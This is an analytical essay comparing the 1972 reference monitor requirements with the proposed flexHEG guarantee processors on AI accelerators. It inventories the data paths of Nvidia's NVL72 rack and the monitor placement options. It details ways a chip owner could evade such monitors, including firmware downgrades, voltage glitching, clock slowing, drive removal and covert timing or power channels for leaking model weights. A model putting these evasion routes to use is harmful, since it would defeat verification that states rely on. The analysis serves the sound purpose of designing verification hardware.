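# Reference monitor principles applied to guarantee processors on AI chips

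## The 1972 requirements and the proposed guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that would sit beside an AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run AI models. It would check whether the accelerator's owner follows agreed rules about the chip's use, and in some versions it would stop work that breaks them. The proposal dates from 2024. Its main purpose is to let states or companies that distrust one another verify each other's promises about AI without revealing their own secrets.

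Computer security has had a standard for devices like the guarantee processor since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force set out what a mechanism needs to enforce access rules against someone determined to get round them. Every access must go through the mechanism, nobody subject to it may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to check completely. The idealised form of such a mechanism is called a reference monitor. This standard is hard for a guarantee processor to meet because the chip beside it is enormous, proprietary and unverified. The central question is whether a small processor can mediate every input, output and interconnect path of such a chip.

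### A hostile user on a shared machine

In the early 1970s, the Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computer at the same time, for users at many terminals, some of whom had no clearance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the conclusions of a ten-member panel from universities, industry and government, including two members from the National Security Agency.

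Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders out. The Air Force surrounded the machine and its users with guards, procedures and encrypted lines, and cleared every user to the level of the most secret file inside. Insiders were by definition no threat, since they were all entitled to see everything. This approach was expensive because units bought separate computers for separate jobs, or did classified work at night, when operators could disconnect the time-sharing terminals. The panel estimated that this added about 40 per cent to the cost of an average system, or roughly $100 million a year across the service.

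When people with different clearances share a machine, the barrier around it no longer helps. The panel called the remaining threat the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who can write and run programs. The engineering problem was the same whether this was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) explained how such a person could attack computers of the time, which had two states. In the user state, the hardware confined each program to its own region of memory. In the supervisor state, where the operating system ran, the hardware suspended that check because the operating system needed to reach everything. The attacker therefore looked for a flaw that would make the operating system act for him, perhaps by giving it invalid parameters or interrupting it at a vulnerable moment. He could then read any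 file on the machine, including the list of passwords. Operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, many of which ran with full privileges, and nobody had a practical way to validate them all.

The panel estimated that breaking into an existing system would cost under $3,000, including a month or less of one analyst's time. Fixing the known flaws did not help much, since the panel expected an attacker to find another within three months. The Air Force knew of "tiger teams" that attacked systems to test them, and none of the known attempts had failed. A failed attempt would have shown only that one team found no way in, not that the system was secure. The panel concluded that designers had to build security in from the start and that there was little chance of adding it later.

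### The reference monitor and its three requirements

The remedy starts by distinguishing subjects from objects. A *subject* is anything that can access something else, such as a user or a program running on the user's behalf. An *object* is anything a subject can access, such as a file, another program, a device or a region of memory. The rules can be written as a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell shows whether that subject may read, write to or execute that object. When a program tries to write to a file, the system checks the cell for that program and file to decide whether to allow it.

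Anderson used "reference monitor" for the idea that every reference by any program to any program, data or device goes through this check. The "reference validation mechanism" is the actual hardware and software that carries the idea out. The requirements apply to the mechanism, the thing somebody has to build:

1. It must be tamper proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

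The first requirement matters because the mechanism's verdicts are worthless if an attacker can alter it. The second requirement is stricter than it looks. The panel argued that any programs exempted from the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper proof and small enough to verify. Each exemption therefore adds to what security engineers later named the trusted computing base, meaning every part of a system whose failure could break the security rule.

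The panel applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But a program had to call GCOS III to read a file, and the machine suspended the register's check while most of GCOS III ran, which violates the second requirement. If GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, the design violates the other two requirements. GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which violates the third, and attackers had broken into it several times, which violates the first. The panel thought the same criticism applied to every other commercial system.

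The two volumes give the third requirement in three forms, which set different standards. Besides the version above, there is one in which analysis and tests must "assure that it is correct", which Anderson explains as the possibility of proving correctness. In another, the mechanism must be small enough to test, "exhaustively if necessary". Taken literally, the exhaustive version would rule out nearly everything, because a device with only 128 bits of internal state can be in 2^128 different states, far more than any tester could visit. Proof is demanding but possible for a small design. The amount of logic allowed in a guarantee processor therefore depends on which version is applied.

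Anderson credited earlier work, namely Butler Lampson's on protection and a 1972 conference paper by G. Scott Graham and Peter Denning, from which the report also took its access matrix. Denning said in 2008 that the reference monitor came from that paper and that he got the idea from Jack Dennis at MIT. The second requirement is now usually called "complete mediation", a phrase that security writers generally credit to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who listed it among their principles for protection in 1975. The US Defense Department later required a reference monitor in the upper grades of its criteria for evaluating secure computers.

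The concept deliberately leaves out user identification, physical protection of the machine by guards and locks, and the security of the lines to the terminals, all of which it assumes are already in place. Anderson also assumed that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults, and remarked that in practice hardware failures had caused few security problems. The Air Force could control who wrote the software. The panel wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment, because an unknown programmer might leave a "trap door", a hidden entrance that a confederate could use later. The compilers that turned the source code into machine instructions also needed certification or an independent check of their output.

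### Accelerators and the networks that join them

An accelerator is a processor specialized for fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, especially matrix multiplication. Most accelerators in use are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google has its own design, the TPU. An ordinary processor, the host CPU, sends the accelerator data and short programs called kernels, usually over PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server.

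Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit in the same package as the computing chip. They hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results of the calculation. The link between the chip and this memory carries more traffic than any other in the machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts its rate on Nvidia's H100 at about 3 terabytes a second. The link to neighbouring accelerators runs at 900 gigabytes a second, and the PCIe route towards the wider network runs at 128 gigabytes a second.

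Training a leading model takes many accelerators. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and work on that scale depends on two networks. The scale-up network joins accelerators within a rack. In Nvidia systems it runs over NVLink, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack uses nine NVLink switches to connect 72 accelerators. The scale-out network is slower and joins the racks over Ethernet or a similar standard called InfiniBand. A network interface controller (NIC) connects a server to the scale-out network. A modern NIC is a small computer with programmable processors and encryption hardware. It can also use direct memory access (DMA), which lets one device read or write another's memory without going through the main processor.

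### What flexHEG is

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would put a guarantee processor on AI chips. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and a memo and an interim report set it out in 2024. ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research, commissioned a three-part report that followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part, gives an overview and makes the case for the idea. The second part, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering, and the third covers international agreements.

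Two states might both be willing to limit some dangerous kind of AI development if each could be sure the other would comply. Checking this would normally require letting inspectors see how the models are made, which neither state wants. A neutral third party could inspect and report only the verdict, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would all trust any existing institution with that role. They propose giving it to a guarantee processor built into the chip.

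The design has two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor, ideally open source and standardised, would sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, with access to the data and instructions passing in either direction. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the accelerator and guarantee processor that either shows signs of tampering or responds to it, for instance by erasing secret keys or disabling the chip. One enclosure could hold a single accelerator or several. "Flexible" refers to the rules, which authorised parties could update after the hardware has left the factory. Updates might be required every three months, and a guarantee processor without the latest update would then block the chip.

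A guarantee processor has many possible uses. It could confirm roughly where a chip is, or limit a model to approved chips so that nobody can copy it elsewhere. It could show that a training run stayed under a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps whose total is a rough measure of a model's capability. It could also certify a model's test results without revealing the model. In the simplest arrangement, the guarantee processor only verifies compliance, signing a certificate that the owner may show to others. In the stricter one, it enforces the rules by preventing the accelerator from doing forbidden work. The proposal leaves open who would set the rules. It could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

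In Dalrymple's original version, the device would independently enforce a rule set agreed by many parties, with no bugs and no possibility of physical tampering, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, came to think this was probably out of reach, at least for the first generations. They now expect the authorities to need some information and somebody to have to inspect the devices from time to time. In April 2025 flexHEG was still a design with a research plan. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version compatible with the leading accelerators would cost between $10 million and $100 million. The prototype they mention was much simpler and measured power consumption.

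### Subject, object and policy on an AI chip

The term "reference monitor" does not appear in Petrie and Aarne's chapters on the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the data path, or in the design overview by Petrie and colleagues. The precedents they cite are more recent and include confidential computing, which uses encryption and signed hardware records to protect a program from the operator of the machine, and Amazon's Nitro cards, which use network hardware as a security boundary between customers. The comparison with the 1972 requirements is an analyst's reading of the flexHEG design, and Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues have not promised to meet those requirements.

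The proposed design still fits the 1972 requirements closely. Petrie and Aarne describe a component on the accelerator's data path, which they call an interlock, as the only way in for data and instructions. This is complete mediation under another name. The enclosure corresponds to the tamper-proof requirement. They favor a dedicated processor partly because it can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and so easier to audit, which matches the third requirement. The 1972 terms correspond to parts of the design as follows.

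| Role | Air Force computer, 1972 | Accelerator with a guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A user's program, or the operating system acting for that user | The chip owner's workload |
| Objects | Files, programs, memory, devices | Computing power, data such as model weights, and links to other chips |
| Policy | Rights derived from military clearances | The agreed rule set |
| Mechanism | A small security kernel with hardware that checks memory references | The guarantee processor, with an interlock on the data path |

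Links are the easiest of the new objects to handle. A rule that accelerator A may send data to B but not to C fits in an ordinary access matrix. Petrie and Aarne would enforce such a rule by having each guarantee processor encrypt what its accelerator sends and give the key only to the approved recipients.

Limits on computing power are harder to enforce. A rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP can't be checked one multiplication at a time, because it limits the total over thousands of chips and perhaps several months. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, seen alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A table lookup is therefore not enough, and the mechanism has to store records of past activity and combine them with those of other guarantee processors. The 1972 panel saw no restriction on the kinds of situation its approach could cover,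 and a monitor with a memory is still a reference monitor. But the memory makes it larger, and each rule that depends on history makes the third requirement harder to meet.

The scheme cannot enforce some rules, such as those that depend on a user's intent. A model searching for weaknesses in a computer system runs the same calculation whether its user means to repair them or exploit them, and Petrie and colleagues accept that a flexHEG device could not distinguish the two cases. Even a perfect reference monitor would have this limitation, because the signals it observes do not include the user's intent.

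The analogy also fits a little less well when a guarantee processor only verifies. A reference monitor refuses a forbidden access before it happens, whereas a guarantee processor that only verifies lets the work run and reports on it afterwards. Complete mediation still matters just as much for claims about what did not happen. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could prove that it had trained no model above some threshold by accounting for every workload in its data centres and showing that together they add up to the total capacity of the chips. If a chip did unrecorded work, the sum would come out wrong or a false certificate would look true.

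Some versions of the flexHEG device would sit off the data path. They would plug into a spare slot and read the accelerator's memory, or measure its power consumption from outside. These versions may be useful and would be quicker to install, but they are only sensors. Accesses can bypass them, so only the interlock design attempts to meet the second 1972 requirement.

### A monitor beside hardware it cannot rely on

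The largest difference is in what underlies the mechanism. The panel's preferred machines used descriptors, short entries in memory that define what a program may do with a given piece of data or code. The processor consulted the relevant descriptor at every reference. The design could tolerate hostile user programs because the processor that ran them also did the checking, and the Air Force trusted that processor.

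Designers of a guarantee processor cannot assume that the hardware running the workload is trustworthy. The workload runs on an accelerator owned by the party under suspicion, and the accelerator's maker keeps its design confidential. The other parties to an agreement cannot confirm that the accelerator works as documented, and they may have reason to fear that somebody has altered it, since the owner physically possesses the chip. A guarantee processor at the edge of the package has access only to data entering or leaving the package, not to the data that the accelerator's arithmetic units fetch from HBM, at about 3 terabytes a second in the H100.

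Petrie and Aarne count this as an advantage. They argue that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which reduces the need to understand its internals and makes it quicker to adapt to new chips. This helps because chip designs change every couple of years and manufacturers guard them closely. It also changes what complete mediation means. The 1972 mechanism checked every reference a program made, whereas the interlock checks everything that enters or leaves the chip and must infer what happened inside.

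How much the guarantee processor can infer depends on which data it trusts. Several of the data sources that Petrie and Aarne list come from the accelerator itself. Performance counters, for example, count the operations the chip has carried out. The list of kernels sent to the chip shows what it was told to do, but they note that this helps only if one trusts the accelerator to execute its instructions. The panel's rule about exemptions applies here. If a verdict depends on the accelerator's own counters, then the accelerator is part of the trusted computing base and must also be tamper proof and small enough to verify, but it is neither.

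A guarantee processor faces the same problem as the Honeywell 635, whose register was small and simple but did not cover everything, and whose operating system covered everything but was far too big to check. The guarantee processor can stay small and monitor the edge of the chip, but then someone must show that the edge has no gaps and that what crosses it reveals enough. Or it can use the accelerator's information about itself, but then the accelerator, one of the most complicated objects anyone manufactures, needs verifying. Petrie and Aarne suggest relying less on the accelerator by having the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results, though it can sample only the work visible to it.

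Different people also have to be convinced. The Air Force could choose and clear its own programmers and certify the result itself, but a treaty has no single authority that could do this for every party. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state subject to verification might help design or manufacture the devices that verify it, and could add a weakness that is hard to find, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. The panel also worried about trap doors, but it could rely on clearances to guard against them. For flexHEG, each party must instead be able to examine the design, and inspections must confirm that the finished chips match it.

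The design then depends on the interlock being the only way into the accelerator. The diagram shows one accelerator and one interlock, connected by a single arrow. A real accelerator also has NVLink connections, a PCIe link to the host and management interfaces. The version that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising for outside developers would put the interlock in the NIC, which mainly handles scale-out network traffic.

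## Listing every path into and out of the accelerator

Without a list of every route, nobody can judge whether the interlock is the only way into the accelerator. The list has to cover everything that crosses a boundary around the accelerator, including connections that only technicians use.

An analyst first chooses a closed surface, such as the edge of the chip's package or the sides of a rack, then lists every component inside it and everything that passes through it. Most of what passes through is signal wiring, but power, coolant and anything a technician can carry also count. For each crossing, the analyst records the direction, the maximum rate, who controls the far end, and whether a monitor could sit there. The analyst must then determine how much forbidden work could go on without anything crossing the surface, because a monitor on the surface cannot record that work.

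### The NVL72 rack

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a good system to practise on because Nvidia sells it as one unit and publishes much of its layout. Nvidia's *Hardware* page lists 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays, two Ethernet switches for management, power shelves and liquid-cooling pipes. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two Grace CPUs, Nvidia's own host processors. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

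The shortest and fastest path runs between each GPU and its HBM. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists its speed as 8 terabytes a second, more than twice the H100's rate. The next link joins the GPUs to their host CPU. Older servers used PCIe for this, but the GB200 uses NVLink-C2C, which runs at 900 gigabytes a second according to Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*. The tray still uses PCIe for network cards and drives. Lenovo Press gives 128 gigabytes a second for a full-width slot in the tray of the newer GB300 version, the same as the H100 figure.

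NVLink bandwidth has doubled since the H100, to 1.8 terabytes a second per GPU. Sun's notes on a demonstration at the 2026 CES trade show give a figure of 3.6 for Rubin, the next generation. In the NVL72, each GPU has 18 NVLink connections. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* shows that each one goes to a different switch chip, so no NVLink cable runs directly between two GPUs. Even GPUs in the same tray exchange NVLink data through a switch outside it.

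Two networks carry the workload's traffic out of the rack. The back-end, or scale-out, network joins racks for training. Each tray has four ConnectX-7 NICs for it, one per GPU, and each NIC carries up to 50 gigabytes a second each way. The front-end network brings in training data, software and users' requests, and sends out answers and saved copies of the model. It runs through two BlueField-3 NICs in each tray, at a combined 100 gigabytes a second each way.

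A third network is for administrators. Every tray has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that can switch the tray on and off, read its sensors and replace its firmware. The BMC has its own Ethernet port, and the BlueField cards add two more for their own controllers. These ports run at one gigabit a second, which is slow by the standards of the rack, but over 90 days one could still carry almost a petabyte.

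The networks share equipment, so listing them by name is not enough. Nvidia's design has five networks on four sets of physical hardware. Storage traffic and ordinary management traffic use the same Ethernet switches. The BMC network starts on its own switches but joins the shared ones further up, where only the switch configuration separates it from the other traffic. Nvidia also provides a route for cluster software on the ordinary network to send commands to the BMCs. The inventory therefore has to cover switch settings as well as cables, because an administrator can change the settings without changing the cabling.

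### Firmware, debug ports, clocks, power and reset

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's control processors, and in this rack most of it arrives through the BMC. An administrator sends a package over the management network and then cycles the power, and can do both remotely with the same tool. Nvidia's *GB200 NVL Update Examples* page shows 23 separately versioned items on one compute tray, including the firmware of each GPU and CPU, and 16 on a switch tray. A whole rack would have more than 550, although many are copies of the same code. This excludes the network cards and power supplies, for which Nvidia issues other packages.

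GPU firmware is the most important path because whoever supplies it can change how the chip's other ports behave. Petrie and Aarne report that an Nvidia GPU contains between 10 and 40 small control cores, and that the system processor built from some of them has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. A monitor in the back-end NIC would not record a firmware change, because the firmware package travels over a different network.

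Nvidia signs its firmware, which keeps out other parties' code but gives little assurance to a state that doesn't trust Nvidia. Signing also doesn't necessarily keep out old firmware. An administrator can set a flag that forces a compute tray back to an earlier version, and the switch trays allow downgrades by default. A downgrade could bring back a flaw that Nvidia has fixed unless the device also enforces a minimum version.

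Debug access lets engineers examine a malfunctioning processor, so it can bypass the other controls. The NVL72 has debug tokens, credentials that unlock diagnostic functions on a compute tray. Nvidia's *Operational Security Requirements* requires the operator to remove the token after use and erase the stored settings of the CPU, the BMC and a second management controller, the HMC. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) records a firmware misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level, though the only consequence it lists is denial of service. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a more serious flaw that could give a BMC administrator control of the HMC.

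Clock, power and reset lines carry no data in normal use, but whoever controls them can change what the chip does. An owner who supplies the guarantee processor's clock signal can slow it down to delay the deadline for the next compulsory update. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace a device's firmware and then disturb the supply voltage just as the device checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly passes. After a reset, an accelerator that restarts faster than its monitor can work unmonitored for a short time, and a guarantee processor loses any running totals it keeps in ordinary memory.

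Some of these lines run far beyond the rack. The power shelves have sockets for a "power brake" signal, and Nvidia expects customers to connect the cluster to the building management system that manages cooling and electricity.

The least technical path is a person carrying a drive out of the building. Each compute tray has four 3.84-terabyte data drives. A technician who took out one full drive every hour would move about a gigabyte a second on average, more than eight times the rate of a BMC's Ethernet socket. Every NVLink switch also has a much slower path, a serial console port that carries text at about 11.5 kilobytes a second. In 90 days, even that port could carry about 90 gigabytes, enough for the weights of a 45-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight.

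Whether a monitor could sit on a path depends largely on how close the path is to the chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), tapping a chip's links to its memory or to other chips would be very difficult. The paper also considers taps on NICs, InfiniBand cables and network switches, but warns that taps further out may reveal too little to be of much use. In the table below, NVLink and PCIe rates are totals for both directions, while network rates are for one direction.

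| Path | Rate in the NVL72 | What it carries | Could a monitor sit on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to HBM | 8 TB/s per GPU (H100: about 3) | Weights, intermediate results | Only inside the package |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | 1.8 TB/s per GPU (H100: 0.9) | Data shared among the 72 GPUs | Very difficult; the switch trays are the likeliest place |
| GPU to host CPU over NVLink-C2C | 900 GB/s | Kernels, input data, shared memory | Only on the circuit board |
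| PCIe inside the tray | 128 GB/s per full-width slot (H100: the same) | Traffic to NICs and drives, DMA | Yes, for the traffic of one slot |
| Back-end network | 50 GB/s per GPU | Training traffic between racks | Yes, at the NIC or the cable |
| Front-end network | 100 GB/s per tray | Data sets, requests, answers, saved models | Yes, at the NIC or the cable |
| Management network | 0.125 GB/s per socket, three sockets per tray | Firmware, power commands, sensor readings | Yes, though it must recognise firmware |
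| Serial consoles | About 11.5 KB/s per NVLink switch | Text commands | Yes, or someone can seal the port |
| Local drives | 15 TB of data storage per tray | Anything the tray has stored | No; this takes seals and inspections |
| Debug access | No published figure | Internal state of the processors | Safer to disable it |
| Clock, power, reset | Not data lines | Timing, energy, restarts | Sensors can detect abnormal signals |
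| Coolant | Not a data line | Heat | Sensors can record temperature and flow |

A verifier cannot complete this list from public documents. Nvidia writes them for people who install and run the rack, so they cover sockets and cables but include little about test points on the circuit boards or the wires that distribute clock signals. The verifier would need the board schematics and would then have to check that the boards match them.

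### Chip, tray or rack

Petrie and Aarne leave open whether the enclosure should hold one chip, a board, a tray or a rack, and mention a whole data centre as the extreme case. Each step up in size turns some of the paths in the table into internal wiring, which a monitor at the new boundary cannot access.

If the boundary is the GPU's package, only the HBM link is internal. Everything else crosses the boundary, including 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink traffic, the link to the host CPU and all the clock, power and debug lines. This boundary leaves the fewest paths unmediated, but the monitor has to keep up with the fastest external links in the industry and fit into a very small space.

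If the boundary is drawn around the tray, the link between GPU and CPU becomes internal, as do PCIe, the local drives and any DMA between devices in the tray. NVLink-C2C also connects the two CPUs, which run a single operating system, so the four GPUs can exchange data through them without that data leaving the tray. The GPUs' NVLink links still cross the boundary, at 7.2 terabytes a second per tray, because they all run to switches outside it.

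At the rack boundary, NVLink also drops off the list, and the remaining paths are manageable. Nvidia counts 72 single-port ConnectX-7 cards and 36 dual-port BlueField-3 cards, which makes 144 network ports, plus the management connections, power and coolant. The ports are standard, and a technician can reach them from the front. But the back-end ports carry at most 7.2 terabytes a second in both directions together, while Nvidia lists 130 terabytes a second for NVLink inside the rack and 576 for HBM. At full speed, the GPUs exchange 18 times as much data with one another over NVLink as with other racks.

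Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to design, since they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. However, a large enclosure has more surface for an attacker to probe, and a single breach exposes every GPU inside. It is also more likely to contain a part that breaks, and for security nobody should open it once it has been closed. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the system keeps working after a few failures. This would be easier in the NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where chips pass data along a grid and a failed chip disrupts the routes.

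### A monitor at the rack's edge

Suppose the only monitor is at the edge of the rack, and the rule forbids training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The size of the gap in monitoring depends on how much work a rack can do by itself.

Nvidia advertises 360 petaFLOPS for the rack in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second). That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in an array, and large training runs seldom use it. The figure without sparsity is half as large, and SemiAnalysis lists 2.5×10^15 operations a second per GPU. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data. With a typical utilisation of 40 per cent, the rack performs

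72 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2×10^16 operations a second.

In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the rack can perform about 5.6×10^23 operations without exchanging anything across its edge. That is only about half a per cent of the 10^26 limit. To reach the limit in 90 days, the owner would need about 180 racks, or some 13,000 GPUs. One rack alone would take 44 years. If the owner trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast, and the rule counted those operations equally, about 90 racks would be enough.

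Racks that train one model together have to exchange updates to its weights, and these updates cross the monitored edges. The monitor may not need to interpret them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting the bandwidth into and out of a group of chips so tightly that they cannot usefully join a larger training run but can still serve text to users. Serving text takes far less bandwidth than training. A rack that produced a million words a second would send out about 6 megabytes a second, while its back-end ports can send 3.6 terabytes a second. The cap would still need a good margin, because some training methods exchange updates only rarely and people can carry drives between racks.

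Under the same report's more general test, a data centre must show that its unverified chip hours are too few for a violation. At the rates above, violating the 10^26 rule takes about 28 million GPU hours, so a rack-edge monitor could leave a few thousand unexplained without weakening the rule.

The answer is the opposite for other rules. A single rack would exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in 161 days and a limit of 10^23 in 16. A rule against retraining a model to remove its safeguards is even harder to enforce. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4×10^19 operations, which one tray could do in about three hours. The model and the data would have to enter the rack first, but they could arrive as part of a permitted job.

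Where the boundary is drawn also determines which rules about connections a monitor can enforce. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests a minimal rule that would restrict only cluster size. A monitor at the edge of a rack could enforce a maximum of 1,000 chips, but not a maximum of eight.

How much a gap in mediation matters therefore depends on what the rule forbids. No single boundary for "always invoked" suits every rule, so a designer who claims that a guarantee processor is always invoked should state both the rule and the boundary. The next table gives the unmediated work that each boundary allows, at the same speed and utilisation.

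| Boundary | GPUs inside | Paths that become internal | Operations possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | HBM | 7.8×10^21 |
| Compute tray | 4 | NVLink-C2C, PCIe, DMA, local drives | 3.1×10^22 |
| Rack | 72 | NVLink | 5.6×10^23 |
| Data centre with 128 racks | 9,216 | Back-end network, most storage and management traffic | 7.2×10^25 |

The last row is the largest cluster in Nvidia's reference design. It could pass 10^26 in about 126 days with all its training traffic inside the building, so a monitor at the outer wall cannot rely on the cluster being too small to do so. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still puts the boundary at the outer wall. Its proposed device would record a time and a short digital fingerprint for all traffic in and out of the data centre, and the owner would later have to show that the declared workloads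 match the record. Unlike the rack-edge argument, this scheme does not depend on limited capacity.

### Channels that no list of wires includes

Even a complete list of wires omits some paths, because a program can send information by changing how long a task takes or how much power it uses, and someone elsewhere can measure the change. A year after the Air Force panel reported, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives private data to a service (a program owned by someone else) and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

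He divided the possible leaks into three categories. *Storage channels* use something that one program can write and another can read. The obvious example is a file, but even a file that the service can only read can work. Many systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so the service can signal one bit at a time by opening or closing the file, and the service's owner can read each bit by checking whether he can open the file for writing. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as a bill, which can hide a few bits in the amount. *Covert channels* are "not intended for information transfer at all". For example, a service might alternate between heavy and light use of the disk while another program measures how much the machine slows down. Noise doesn't prevent this, because a suitable code can get a message through any channel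 that has some effect, however small.

All three exist in the NVL72. The drives and system logs are storage. The answers that a rack sends to users are a legitimate, high-bandwidth channel. At 6 megabytes a second, a rack would send 47 terabytes of text in 90 days. If a cheat could hide one bit in every hundred, that text would contain 470 gigabytes of hidden data. The bandwidth cap that stops racks from training together would not stop a model from leaking out slowly this way.

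*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a covert channel between two GPUs that share an NVLink connection. To send a bit, a program on one GPU either floods the link with traffic or leaves it quiet. A program on the other GPU repeatedly times transfers of a fixed size, and a slow transfer means the link was busy. The channel carried about 70 kilobits a second, with 4.8 per cent of the bits wrong. The contents of the transfers don't matter, so a monitor that inspected or encrypted every packet would find nothing unusual.

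Zhang and colleagues also found leaks through Nvidia's performance counters, which add up the traffic of every program on a shared link. On Google's cloud, a program in one virtual machine could use the counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters another virtual machine was drawing, even though the two had no permitted way to communicate. Nvidia offers a patch that restricts access to the counters, but customers of the major clouds could install an older driver without it. The experiments used directly connected P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old. Systems with NVLink switches were left for later work, so the leak rate in an NVL72 is unknown.

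Power and heat can carry messages too. Shmatikov lists power consumption as a covert channel in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. A program that switches between heavy and light work changes the rack's power draw, and anyone who can read the meters on the power shelves can decode the pattern. Heat would be slower, since the coolant takes time to warm up. Both channels can also carry messages in. If the building's operator restricts the power or lets the coolant get warmer, the GPUs may slow down, and a program can detect this by timing its own work. An enclosure cannot close the heat channel completely, because the heat has to get out. Even the sealed coolant loop that Petrie and Aarne suggest, which keeps the liquid inside, passes its heat to a second loop outside.

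Lampson's strictest remedy, total isolation, forbids the confined program from calling on any other program, and he thought it quite impractical. His next rule was that anything the confined program calls on must be trusted or confined as well. For the rack, this means every NIC, switch and BMC has to go inside the boundary or into the trusted computing base. For the covert channels, he proposed that the customer decide in advance what an observer will be able to measure, and that the system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. An NVL72 could do something similar by sending traffic at a constant rate and using constant power, but this would waste much of the rack's value.

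All of this requires finding the channels first. Lampson thought their number was finite but saw no rigorous way to identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity, and an NVL72 is far more complex than that. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the easier alternative of limiting how much information the covert channels can carry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes this approach, and its scheme for network taps requires the verifier to confirm that no significant amount of data moves through side channels.

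Whether a channel is significant again depends on the rule. Suppose someone found a channel across the rack's edge as fast as the one Zhang and colleagues measured. If the errors were random, correcting them would use a little over a quarter of the capacity, and about 50 gigabytes would get through in 90 days, enough for one copy of a 25-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. Two racks training such a model together could exchange a full set of updates only once every 90 days, which would be too slow to be useful, but a thief could steal the whole finished model in that time.

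## Choosing where the guarantee processor sits

Once a designer has drawn a boundary and listed the paths that cross it, they must choose a physical location for the guarantee processor. The location determines which paths it can reach and what it can do about the traffic on them. Petrie and Aarne consider positions from the accelerator's own silicon to ordinary software on the host CPU. The inner positions can cover the most, but using them requires the chip maker's cooperation. Outside developers have a better chance of using the outer positions, which cover much less.

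### Reading, standing in line and holding a key

A monitor that only *reads* gets a copy of the data, as does a tap on a network cable or a card that fetches pieces of the accelerator's memory by DMA. It cannot stop the original data from reaching their destination. A monitor that sits *in line* receives the data first and has to pass them on, so it can delay or drop them. A monitor that *holds a key* need not handle the data at all. The data travel encrypted, and the recipient cannot use them until the monitor releases the key.

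Only a monitor that sits in line or holds a key mediates in the 1972 sense, because a reader cannot refuse an access before it happens. A designer could connect a reader to the chip's power supply so that it stops the chip when it finds a violation, and for some rules that would be good enough. At the NVL72 rates used earlier, 13,000 GPUs perform about 8×10^21 operations in ten minutes, less than a hundredth of a per cent of a 10^26 limit, so a ten-minute delay would do little harm. A reader enforcing a rule against copying a model elsewhere would nearly always react too late, because a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight passes through one back-end NIC in under three seconds.

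A guarantee processor that reads a copy of the accelerator's memory also depends on the component that supplies the copy. If the accelerator supplies it, a modified accelerator can return false data.

The monitor can use encryption to control access to data only if it controls the keys and every port encrypts. If the accelerator encrypts with its own keys, the monitor can't control who decrypts the data. The accelerator also holds the data in readable form, so it could send them out through any port that doesn't encrypt. Even when both conditions are met, a key gives coarser control than an in-line check, because the monitor decides only once, when it releases the key, and the recipient can then decrypt everything sent under that key. Replacing keys at short intervals reduces this problem.

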